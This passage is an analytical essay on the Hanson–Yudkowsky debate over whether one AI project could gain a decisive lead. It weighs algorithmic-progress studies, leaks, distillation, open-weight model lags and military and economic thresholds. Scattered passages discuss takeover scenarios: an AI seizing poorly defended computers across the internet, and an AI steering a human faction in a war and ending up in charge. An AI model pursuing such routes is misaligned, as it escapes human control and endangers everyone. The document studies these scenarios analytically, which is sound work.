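Hanson's 2014 post *Irreducible Detail* gives a more general reason to expect many small improvements. He argues that in several fields, our best theories imply that no simple theory will ever predict the details with little effort. Finance theory implies that few people can often forecast the returns of particular assets, because the ability would be worth so much. There is probably no general way to break all codes, and ecologists do not expect a simple theory to predict which species live where. Hanson adds intelligence to this list because he thinks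 the architecture organising a mind's many modules usually matters much less than having more and better modules. He called this his main reason for doubting a local explosion. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that even an insect's intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly.

A commenter on the 2014 post objected that some of these examples are hard to predict because people respond to each new theory. Traders act on any pattern they discover until it disappears, and code makers fix weaknesses, but nobody changes the nature of intelligence in response to AI research.

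Even if intelligence consists of a great mass of detail, it does not follow that people have to find the details one by one. A simple general method might learn them from data.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large jumps came from human evolution. By his figures, humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago, and a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of ours. Yet four chimpanzees together cannot do what one human can, and chimpanzees understand nowhere near 95% of what we do. He inferred that a few changes to a mind's design, or a larger brain, can increase ability far more than adding minds of the old kind. If so, an industry with many weaker AIs might be unable to compete with a single better one.

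He suspected that a cascade of changes had made the difference, rather than one mutation. A better ability to model other individuals would have led to better self-awareness, then to language and politics, and then to stronger selection for wit. He also said that the case only "lightly" suggested a critical threshold in general intelligence, because a few million years is long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation.

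Hanson's first reply was that useful genes cannot easily cross between species, so chimpanzees couldn't copy what made humans successful, whereas people copy one another all the time. His second was that humans won mainly by sharing innovations. He developed this point in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that the writer Luke Muehlhauser quotes. At first, the modest difference between human and primate brains let humans innovate faster but didn't directly make them better at tasks. Sharing culture plausibly has a threshold below which a group loses skills about as fast as it gains them, so a small difference in brains could have a very large effect.

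This explanation is at least as plausible as Yudkowsky's, but it also implies that a small change in a mind can sometimes decide which species dominates. It differs from his on who benefits, because the winner was a whole population that shared its discoveries, and no single human outgrew the rest. Language models already start with much of human culture because they learn from what people have written, so they can't gain the same advantage by crossing that threshold again. There may be other thresholds, since an AI can pass a learned skill to its copies exactly, which no human teacher can do, but a single evolutionary case isn't enough evidence to settle whether there are.

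Yudkowsky also expected jumps from hardware. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors whose planned changes to itself would take another fifty years. It might then take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent more machines legally. He guessed that ten thousand times as much computing power might speed up its progress only tenfold, but that would still cut fifty years to five, and every later improvement would run on all the new hardware. Like Bostrom's example of an AI on a desktop computer, the scenario depends on a capable AI that is still small, but the leading models already fill whole data centres.

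### One architecture, many skills

In December 2008, Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that one could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematically inspired architecture. Developers have since done something close to this. They train a neural network with one general design, the Transformer, to predict enormous amounts of text, and then train it further on tasks and feedback. The resulting systems write software, translate between languages and prove theorems.

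Yudkowsky's view was not much closer to what happened. Asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered, "I think emphatically not." He also listed five ways in which people convince themselves that they can build AI without understanding intelligence, one of which was to run the best available neural network on a supercomputer as powerful as a brain. He granted that two of the others, copying a brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually. Developers later got very far with large neural networks without the deep understanding he thought they needed.

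Language models partly fit both views. Their architecture is general and fairly compact, as Yudkowsky expected. But it can do very little before training, and its abilities afterwards depend on billions of learned numbers that nobody designed. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of humanity's accumulated content, which describes well what a language model gets from training on text. He did not foresee that a general method would extract this content automatically.

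That mistake matters for his wider argument. If communities had to build the content of a mind piece by piece, no single project could do it alone. But a company with enough chips and text can now acquire much of that content in one training run. The text still comes from millions of people, but they don't have to be the company's partners or customers.

### Measuring the steps

Researchers have recently tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from large steps. They usually ask how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same performance. A method that needs half as much counts as one doubling, which allows a rough comparison with Hanson's twenty doublings.

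Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for a gain estimated in an earlier study, which found that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed or removed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much computing power it then needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most components accounted for less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would have made a small Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as its predecessor, but the measured figure was 7.9.

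The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared modern Transformers with versions that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. The later improvements helped small and large models about equally, but the switch from LSTMs to Transformers helped larger models more. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers estimated that the switch produced a gain of about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and 352-fold at those of 2023.

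The other large step was a better rule for dividing computing power between bigger models and more training text, which multiplied the gain by 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two steps made up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. That gain was 3,360-fold, well short of the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

This is good evidence that progress in architecture has been lumpy, as Yudkowsky expected. But the large step mainly helped developers with a lot of computing power. With very little computing power, all the gains combined, including published estimates for better data, came to less than 100-fold. A small secret project could not have used the Transformer to overtake the world, and might not have noticed how good it was. The researchers point out that such discoveries can look modest in small experiments. An earlier rule for dividing computing power was wrong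 partly because it was based on work with small models.

The exact figures are much less certain than the general pattern. The two large steps account for most of the gain even if the measured difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers is 25% too high or too low. But the largest networks the study tested had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), and it leaves out everything since 2023, including the training methods behind reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) criticised an earlier version of the study for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of computing power.

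*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates what such scale dependence could mean for a laboratory that automates its research. In an extreme case, capability is the product of algorithm quality *A* and computing power *T*, but better algorithms stop helping once *A* exceeds *T*:

capability = *T* × min(*A*, *T*)

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't get past *T*², however good its algorithms become. This would severely limit a local explosion. But developers kept building larger models, which may be why researchers found algorithms that work best at large scale. If chips stopped getting more plentiful, researchers might look for and find other kinds.

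Hanson's million-fold gain may already have happened across the industry. Ho guesses that better software now cuts the computing power needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. At the central rate, the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would bring a gain of about a million. No developer took over the world in that time, but many laboratories shared in the progress, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if one of them made all of it alone. Ho also finds a million-fold gain hard to explain by architecture, since the two models' architectures are not very different, and suspects that better data and the dependence of gains on scale were both important.

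Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They trained small models with different combinations of openly published model-building recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

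| Source of gain | Measured by | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to Transformers | Gundlach and colleagues | 352 | 8.5 |
| Better division of computing power | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Other changes, 2012–2023 | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Better data, 2019–2025 | Patel and Han | 12 | 3.6 |
| Better model recipes, 2019–2025 | Patel and Han | 3.7 | 1.9 |

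The rows can't simply be added up, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to more than a thousand times the computing power that Patel and Han used. But the studies conflict less than they seem to, because Patel and Han's comparison starts two years after the Transformer appeared and leaves out the largest step. Both studies found fairly modest gains from later changes to the architecture.

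The gains from data look much more like what Hanson called content. They came from many choices about which pages to collect, how to extract the text and what to throw away. They were also largely independent of the model, since separate effects of recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores. Better text therefore improved old and new designs alike, which is roughly what Hanson meant by modular. The balance may be different in the largest models. Patel and Han think that big models can tolerate worse data, and that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

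Millidge (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, based on experience in the field rather than measurements. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to larger and better-targeted data. AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for their models. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge as rules. Lenat's view that someone would have to supply the content has therefore held up better than his method of supplying it.

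Many small improvements do not necessarily favour many competitors, though. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better data by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. A laboratory with enough automated researchers, and enough chips for their experiments, might then need much less help from a large outside community.

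Another advance as large as the Transformer could also give one laboratory a substantial lead. The Transformer's 77-fold gain at 2017 budgets equals just under two years of ordinary progress at Ho's central rate of tenfold a year, or about four years at an earlier estimate of threefold a year. Those leads are within the range that Bostrom found for strategic technologies, and would be decisive only if the takeoff were fast enough.

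A laboratory would also have to keep the discovery to itself. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) accepts that leading companies may keep some innovations from spreading, but concludes that models built on small budgets would still catch up in the long run if the field kept sharing some of its progress. Google's researchers invented the Transformer and published it in 2017, and Google's rivals built their own models on it.

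## Secrecy, leaks and trade between AI projects

Google published the Transformer architecture for others to use. A laboratory that expected its next discovery to give it control of the world would have good reason to keep it secret, but whether it could would depend on how easily its work leaks and how much it needs from other people.

### What separates the best from the second best

Hanson's 2008 list of fifteen factors, which included lumpiness, started from the question of how much better the best product will be than the others when several firms compete to make the next version of, say, a lawnmower or mobile phone. The list appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky.

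Several factors widen the gap between AI projects. Firms with unequal resources make unequal products, and if each win brings in more money and talent, the inequality keeps growing. Lumpy progress also widens the gap, as the last section showed. If something valuable is easy to seize and defend, the first firm to take it gains a further advantage.

Other factors narrow the gap. If information about a firm's work leaks, the others copy whatever works best. Shared standards make leaks more useful, because a firm can do more with a rival's idea if both build their products similarly. A firm that buys its inputs from others passes some of its gains on to its suppliers. Firms that own large shares in one another may mind less if the other wins, and so share more information.

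Having more competitors makes it less likely that one firm will pull far ahead of all the others, but it leaves the typical firm further behind the leader. If firms' quality follows a bell curve, the best of three evenly matched firms beats the runner-up by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the best of ten does so by 0.54. The leader's margin over the average firm, however, rises from 0.85 to 1.54.

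Yudkowsky was particularly interested in a factor he added and called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term "recursivity", and saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

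### Leaks in history

Hanson thinks leaks explain most of the difference in how far the winners got ahead in the great transitions of the past. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other form on Earth, and humans gained a vast lead over other animals. In both cases the losers had almost no way to copy the winners. Farmers and industrialists also had large advantages over the people who came before them, but their neighbours could copy them, so nobody got nearly so far ahead.

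Industrial techniques leaked abroad even when governments tried to prevent it. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machinery, left for the United States in 1789, and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island.

The pattern fits Hanson's explanation, but it is based on four cases that differ in many other ways. Leaks also take time. Japan began to industrialise about a hundred years after Britain, and during that time Britain conquered most of India.

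Carl Shulman objected that organisations quite often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and gave Google and the investment firm Renaissance as examples. Armies have kept many secrets for much longer when the people involved supported their aims. Shulman thought that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists were communists, and that it kept its secrets from Nazi Germany more successfully.

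Hanson replied that he had never said secrets are never kept, only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees. That is true, but a laboratory could leak far more than humans did and still have each discovery to itself for a year before its rivals learned of it.

### Dreams of autarky

A project that keeps its work secret may still depend on trade with others. In a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson complained that futurists keep imagining self-sufficient units, such as space colonies that make nearly everything they use or a single device that can manufacture almost anything. He suspected that people still picture their ideal community as a small, largely self-sufficient tribe. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica or under the sea than in space, but hardly anyone wants to build one there.

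Hanson put the idea of one group taking over the world through sudden technical advances in the same category, because it needs two unlikely conditions. Progress in some field would have to depend only on advances in that field, which a small group could keep producing at will, and that progress alone would have to be enough for the group to dominate everything else. He granted that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but argued that small groups that trade are too, and that they remain far ahead.

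Yudkowsky agreed that depending on other companies slows a project down. If UberTool bought its chips and electricity, it could not improve the chips or make the electricity cheaper, so its improvements could compound only in the work it did itself. Someone who took a modern computer back to 1950 could not conquer the world with it, because the computing industry relies on a chain of chip factories.

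He thought that advanced enough technology would remove this limit. A machine that could build copies of itself from raw materials would not need outside suppliers, and researchers running as software on such machines would give a project its own research department. Races between projects of this kind would be much less stable. If the researchers thought 10,000 times as fast as people, a lead of fifty minutes would give them about a year of extra thinking time.

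No AI company is close to this. They depend on outside chip designers, chip factories and power companies, and some depend on other firms to run their models. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscribers within three days because it was short of computing power. It still planned to publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run it. Other companies could then run K3 on their own machines (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), making it available to far more users than Moonshot could have reached by keeping everything in-house.

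### Can AIs trade what they have learned?

Yudkowsky expected AIs to have trouble sharing knowledge even if their owners wanted them to. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it. Even if they run the same code, each has in effect described the apple in a private language, and they need a common one before they can exchange what they have learned. This is much harder if they have different designs.

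He pointed out that in 2008 nobody could buy a standard package of learned knowledge and plug it into a new AI program. A programmer could sometimes get a database of examples, but the program still had to learn from them afresh. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to sell to an AI with different code. Each AI would therefore keep its own gains and the growth from reinvesting them.

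Yudkowsky made an exception for general algorithms, which many kinds of AI might use. But an AI that could understand such an algorithm and install it in itself would already be able to do AI research, and he expected the takeoff to have started by then.

Hanson replied that nearly every new technology comes in a wide range of styles at first and then settles on one. Some cars once ran on steam, and some cities sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Commercial developers try much harder than academic visionaries to match one another's standards, since those who keep unusual standards are usually marginalized.

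AI has developed much as Hanson expected in this respect, with most leading language models now using some version of the Transformer. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky's prediction. Fast Company Middle East describes companies sending a model many prompts designed to draw out its reasoning, then collecting the responses. The companies don't need to know anything about the model's code or internal concepts, because ordinary text serves as the common language that Yudkowsky thought AIs would lack.

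He was right that the second model has to learn its own concepts, such as that of an apple, because nobody copies them over from the first. He also noted that when computing power is cheap, it is easier to share data and repeat the learning. He took this as a reason for gains to stay local. But a capable model can write data that contains much of what it has learned, so sharing data can also spread the gains.

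It is hard to tell how much distillation, which Google has long complained about, has helped Chinese developers. They sometimes release models that rival American ones within days or weeks of the American release, but that speed does not prove copying. The Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5 within a week of a similar model in Anthropic's Claude Opus series, and Fast Company Middle East reports no suggestion that GLM-5 borrowed from it.

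Distillation is also a limited way of catching up, because it transfers only what users can see in a model's outputs. By itself, it is more useful for approaching a leader than for passing one. It also requires access, so a laboratory could prevent most of it by no longer selling its best model. In the spillover model, this might be worth the lost revenue. A rival could still steal the model's weights, which would at once transfer everything the model had learned.

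### How long leads last now

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long a leader's abilities stay exclusive. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

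Other measurements give longer lags for particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes how the research organisation Epoch AI compares models on a general index and on a separate one for cybersecurity. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests and found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, eight of them with private questions.

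| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model, general ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Best open models, general ability, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Best open model, cybersecurity, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Open models, public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
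| Open models, private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months |

Chinese models lagged the frontier by 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. But most of these figures measure how far a particular group of followers trails the leader, and the next competitor may be much closer. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, and Google's Gemini was closer to the frontier than it had been since February.

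Trailing projects have also repeatedly caught up with the leaders, then fallen behind again. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Meta's open Llama 2 had a combined score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as perpetually catching up while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

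These numbers fit Hanson's view fairly well. Leading companies have exclusive use of their advances for months, but none has turned that into a lead of several years.

### Why rankings may understate a lead

Public tests may understate the gap between leading AI developers and their followers. Developers can practise on public questions, or include them in the training text by accident, which raises scores without a matching gain in ability. This narrows the measured gap if followers do it more than leaders. On the tests in *How far behind are open models?*, keeping the questions private roughly doubled the measured gap.

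The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later, because the model had not changed. A model's lag is therefore smallest on the day it is released.

More importantly, rankings cover only the models that companies have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival matches it three months after the release, the real lead is six months. Followers also hold models back, though sometimes only briefly. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that he was already using Moonshot's model on 23 October, twelve days before the weights came out.

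Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how a company can use such a lead. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced the model as the first that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu had an open model with similarly strong abilities.

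Restricting access to Mythos Preview gave the defenders a useful head start but did not keep the ability exclusive for long. Few outsiders could use the model, so distilling it is unlikely to explain much of Zhipu's progress. Zhipu may have relied on its own research, published work and the outputs of other models. Rivals working on the same problem with similar methods can catch up without a leak.

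### Computing power does not leak

Yudkowsky's additions to Hanson's list included whether more than one competitor can use a resource at once. Unlike a chip, an idea can be used by any number of laboratories at once.

Computing power is very unevenly spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) show that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

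Zhipu came within months of Anthropic on much less money, which is good evidence that ideas spread. But a company that matches or copies a rival's model can still do less with it if it has fewer chips. If two companies have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips, that company can run about ten times as many AI researchers. This inequality should matter more as AI does more of the research.

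User feedback may be another resource that followers can't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from their users. More users would then mean better models, which would attract more users. This is Hanson's cumulative advantage, but it works only for a company that sells its product widely, which also exposes its models to distillation.

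No single company has most of the world's AI computing power. PodRocket cites Epoch AI estimates that give Google about 25%, Meta and OpenAI about 11% each, and Anthropic about 6%. A company with a quarter of the computing power might win if its rivals stayed divided, but that would be very different from the scenario Hanson describes, in which a small team outgrows everyone else.

### When a short lead could be enough

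A lead of a few months might still be decisive if progress were fast enough. Yudkowsky thought that whether a lead was decisive depended on the technology. With some technologies, no project would pull far ahead even if they all kept their work secret. He thought others, such as nanotechnology, would let one project win, but only if projects didn't share their work. He expected AI to be more extreme, so that a project could stop sharing at some point and still take over. Hanson worried that such expectations could be self-fulfilling, because people who think they are in a total war stop trading and start hoarding.

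Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year technological lead over everyone else could probably have conquered the world. He argued that the lead needed should shrink in proportion as progress speeds up. If AI brings change 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and companies already have leads that long.

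Kokotajlo later described a serious mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, the rival is a year behind. If the rival gains ideas ten times as fast, the same secrets put it only about five weeks behind.

A project that made all its own progress would avoid this, because its stock of secrets would grow as fast as everything else. Kokotajlo compares two such projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public work, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

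The six-month example in the background section, where the leader ended up 8,000 times as capable, kept the time gap fixed. It therefore assumed that the leader didn't rely on progress made outside its own project.

A simple version of Kokotajlo's model shows how much the leader would have to do for itself. Suppose each project finds new ideas in proportion to the ideas it already has, and a constant share *s* of the leader's progress comes from its own secret work. If a lead starts at *L* years and progress becomes *M* times as fast, the lead is then worth

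*L* × *M*^*s*

years of progress at the old speed. On Kokotajlo's guess, it becomes decisive at about 30. With progress 100 times as fast, the formula gives these values:

| Starting lead | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 7 months | 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 58 |
| 3 years | 4.8 | 12 | 30 | 300 |

With the leads companies have now, speed alone would make a project's lead decisive only if the project did nearly all of its own research and kept it secret. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one corporation. On this model, 30% looks too low, unless the corporation's share grew a lot during the takeoff or a lead much shorter than 30 years were enough. A large AI workforce could increase that share, particularly if rivals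 had far fewer chips.

The share is also larger for a country than for a company. Paul Christiano doubts that a company could get so far ahead, but he told Kokotajlo that a major world power plausibly could, and that it might eventually win a war easily. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, but to get that far ahead it would have to stop its many competing companies from selling and publishing what they learn.

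Faster progress could also make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review pointed out that spying and staff moves may continue at a human pace while research accelerates. If a theft takes six months to arrange and use, and progress is 100 times as fast, the thief gets ideas 50 years out of date at the old pace of research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect he had overlooked. Distillation would not have the same delay, since software can do most of the work, but the leader can prevent much of it by keeping its best models private.

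To help avoid such a race, Kokotajlo and many co-authors have since written *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence. In the plan, according to Lawfare, the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research. If each could see what the other was discovering, neither could accumulate enough secrets to gain a decisive lead.

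## Gaining control without outgrowing the world economy

The growth calculations in earlier sections compared a project's economy with that of the entire rest of the world, but rulers have seldom had as many resources as everyone else combined. Governments worldwide spend about 2.5% of economic output on their armed forces, and most keep control of their own countries with roughly that share. A project might therefore take control while other people still produced most of the world's goods, if it could defeat or win over a small but well-chosen part of the world.

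### How large a project would have to be

Diego Caleiro, a commenter in Grace's reading group, objected to Christiano's estimate that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity. Caleiro thought a project could aim at a smaller target than the world economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. He also thought it could steal wealth, and if it did so faster than the world created new wealth, it could end up with most of what everyone else had made.

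Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. The figures for 2014 support this. World output was about $80 trillion and military spending about $1.8 trillion, so a billion-dollar team would have needed an 1,800-fold gain to match the military budgets. Caleiro's smaller target makes the task only a little easier, since an 1,800-fold gain takes about 11 doublings and a 10,000-fold gain takes a little over 13.

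The starting budget matters more. A company that spent $100 billion a year would need only about a thirtyfold gain to match what the world now spends on its armed forces. Budgets are a crude measure of military strength, though, because they leave out weapons bought in earlier years, including nuclear ones.

Christiano thought force was more likely to hurt a leading project than to help it. He thought AI was better suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of people and equipment. If a firm came to dominate the economy, others would probably confiscate its assets before it could seize theirs. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he expected the world to prepare once human-level AI looked plausible. Bostrom also thought that governments might take over a promising project, and that a large project would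 be easier to watch than a small secret one. The data centres that leading AI companies now need are very hard to hide.

Christiano thought the more realistic danger was a sudden change in which resources matter. If the ability to do AI research went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The change would have to be a surprise, because otherwise competitors would buy the same resources first. Computing power is no longer likely to surprise people in this way, since everyone in the industry wants it, and the largest holder has about a quarter. Even if computing power came to make up 90% of the world's resources, that company's share would give it about 23% of the total. A sudden rise in the value of a model that only one company had would be more dangerous.

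Even an AI that could do more than all of humanity might not put anyone in charge. Grace pointed out that its copies could work for many owners with different aims, as has happened with most new technologies.

### Cortés and Pizarro

Joshua Fox, another member of the group, offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of a decisive advantage. A few hundred men with better technology defeated millions, and Fox thought that two successes, by Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, ruled out a fluke. Other commenters answered that European diseases did much to defeat the empires, that the Spaniards captured or killed their opponents' leaders, and that large numbers of local rebels fought on the Spanish side. The rebels wrongly expected to keep a privileged position afterwards.

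Kokotajlo replied some years later that an AI could have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was following the AI's advice, and the AI would somehow be in charge when the fighting stopped.

This deals with the allies but not with the diseases, which killed a large part of the population without anyone planning it. Fox's count also leaves out the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who was sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, later led some 300 men into the interior of Florida, and four of them survived. And the conquerors' advantages came from thousands of years of separate development, whereas AI companies are months apart and can study one another's products. The conquests are good evidence that a small force can take over an economy vastly larger than its own, but we can't infer much from them about how often this would happen between rivals who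 know each other well.

*Situational Awareness* gives a more recent example, the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. The coalition's weapons were better, but not incomprehensibly so, and the essay suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. But the coalition was also far richer than Iraq, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it found governing the country much harder than defeating its army.

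### Whether expecting a winner causes a war

Governments and companies act on what they expect, even if it is wrong. Hanson argued in "Total Tech Wars" (29 November 2008, in Hanson and Yudkowsky) that people can see any new technology as a race between opponents, and any conflict as a total war. A group that believes its opponents want total victory will conclude that it must not cooperate with them or tolerate much dissent or luxury at home. If a substantial group believes there is a total war, that belief is enough to create one. The fighting may not start immediately, because a group may do better to grow quietly and convert its resources into military power at the end.

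Hanson thought people were too ready to see technology as winner-take-all. Governments had wasted money on many projects on the theory that their region had to win a race, and they tended to overestimate the advantage of being first. Anyone who thought AI was more winner-take-all than other technologies needed an argument that did not rest on what other people might believe.

Yudkowsky answered the next day in *Singletons Rule OK*. He used "winner-take-all technology" to mean one that tends to give some local group the option of becoming a singleton, whatever the group does with that option. In the comments, he said that only Hanson had brought up total war, and compared him to a libertarian who overhears some socialists talking and is shocked that they want babies to starve, when nobody else has mentioned babies.

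He also did not think that beliefs would decide the matter, since he expected AI to let one project take over even if everyone had shared until then. An AI that could get 10 units of what it valued by trading, or 1,000 by taking over the universe, would take over unless its goals ruled this out.

Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if AI turned out to be winner-take-all. Hanson first said that in a total war he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values, and later that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. But he maintained that announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounds like declaring total war. Yudkowsky objected that he had not stabbed anyone and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket.

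Hanson replied, in probably his best point of the exchange, that a person who shows he means to squash an ant could get hurt if he has badly underestimated the ant. Similarly, a project that can't take over the world may still provoke a dangerous conflict by saying that it will.

Governments have since begun to talk in the way he feared. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, and that President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. They do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so if the US races, it could turn China into the rival it aims to beat.

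### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might come to dominate without attacking anyone. The research organisation Forethought examined this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (2025), leaving aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

At present a country can't quickly turn its output into more workers. If AI and robots did all the work, it could, and each increase in output would pay for more labour, which would speed up growth. Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than a rival's and both grow at 3% a year. The leader is then about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, still 14 years apart, until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead and its economy will be 128 times as large as the rival's.

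Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade extensively grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and thinks AI might bring a country to that share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output similarly rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1 to 3 to 8 to 3, giving the United States about 72% of the world total. The same calculation gives China two-thirds.

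This is a generous use of the British case. Britain started from almost nothing and after four centuries still produced less than a tenth of world output. A country that already produces a quarter of the total has much less room to multiply its share.

The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, but a bloc could split. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and partners who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together. A single country would not have this problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

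The leader might also have to manage without foreign suppliers. Forethought imagines that an end to trade could cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. If the leader's economy then doubled every year, or even every week, it would soon make up the loss.

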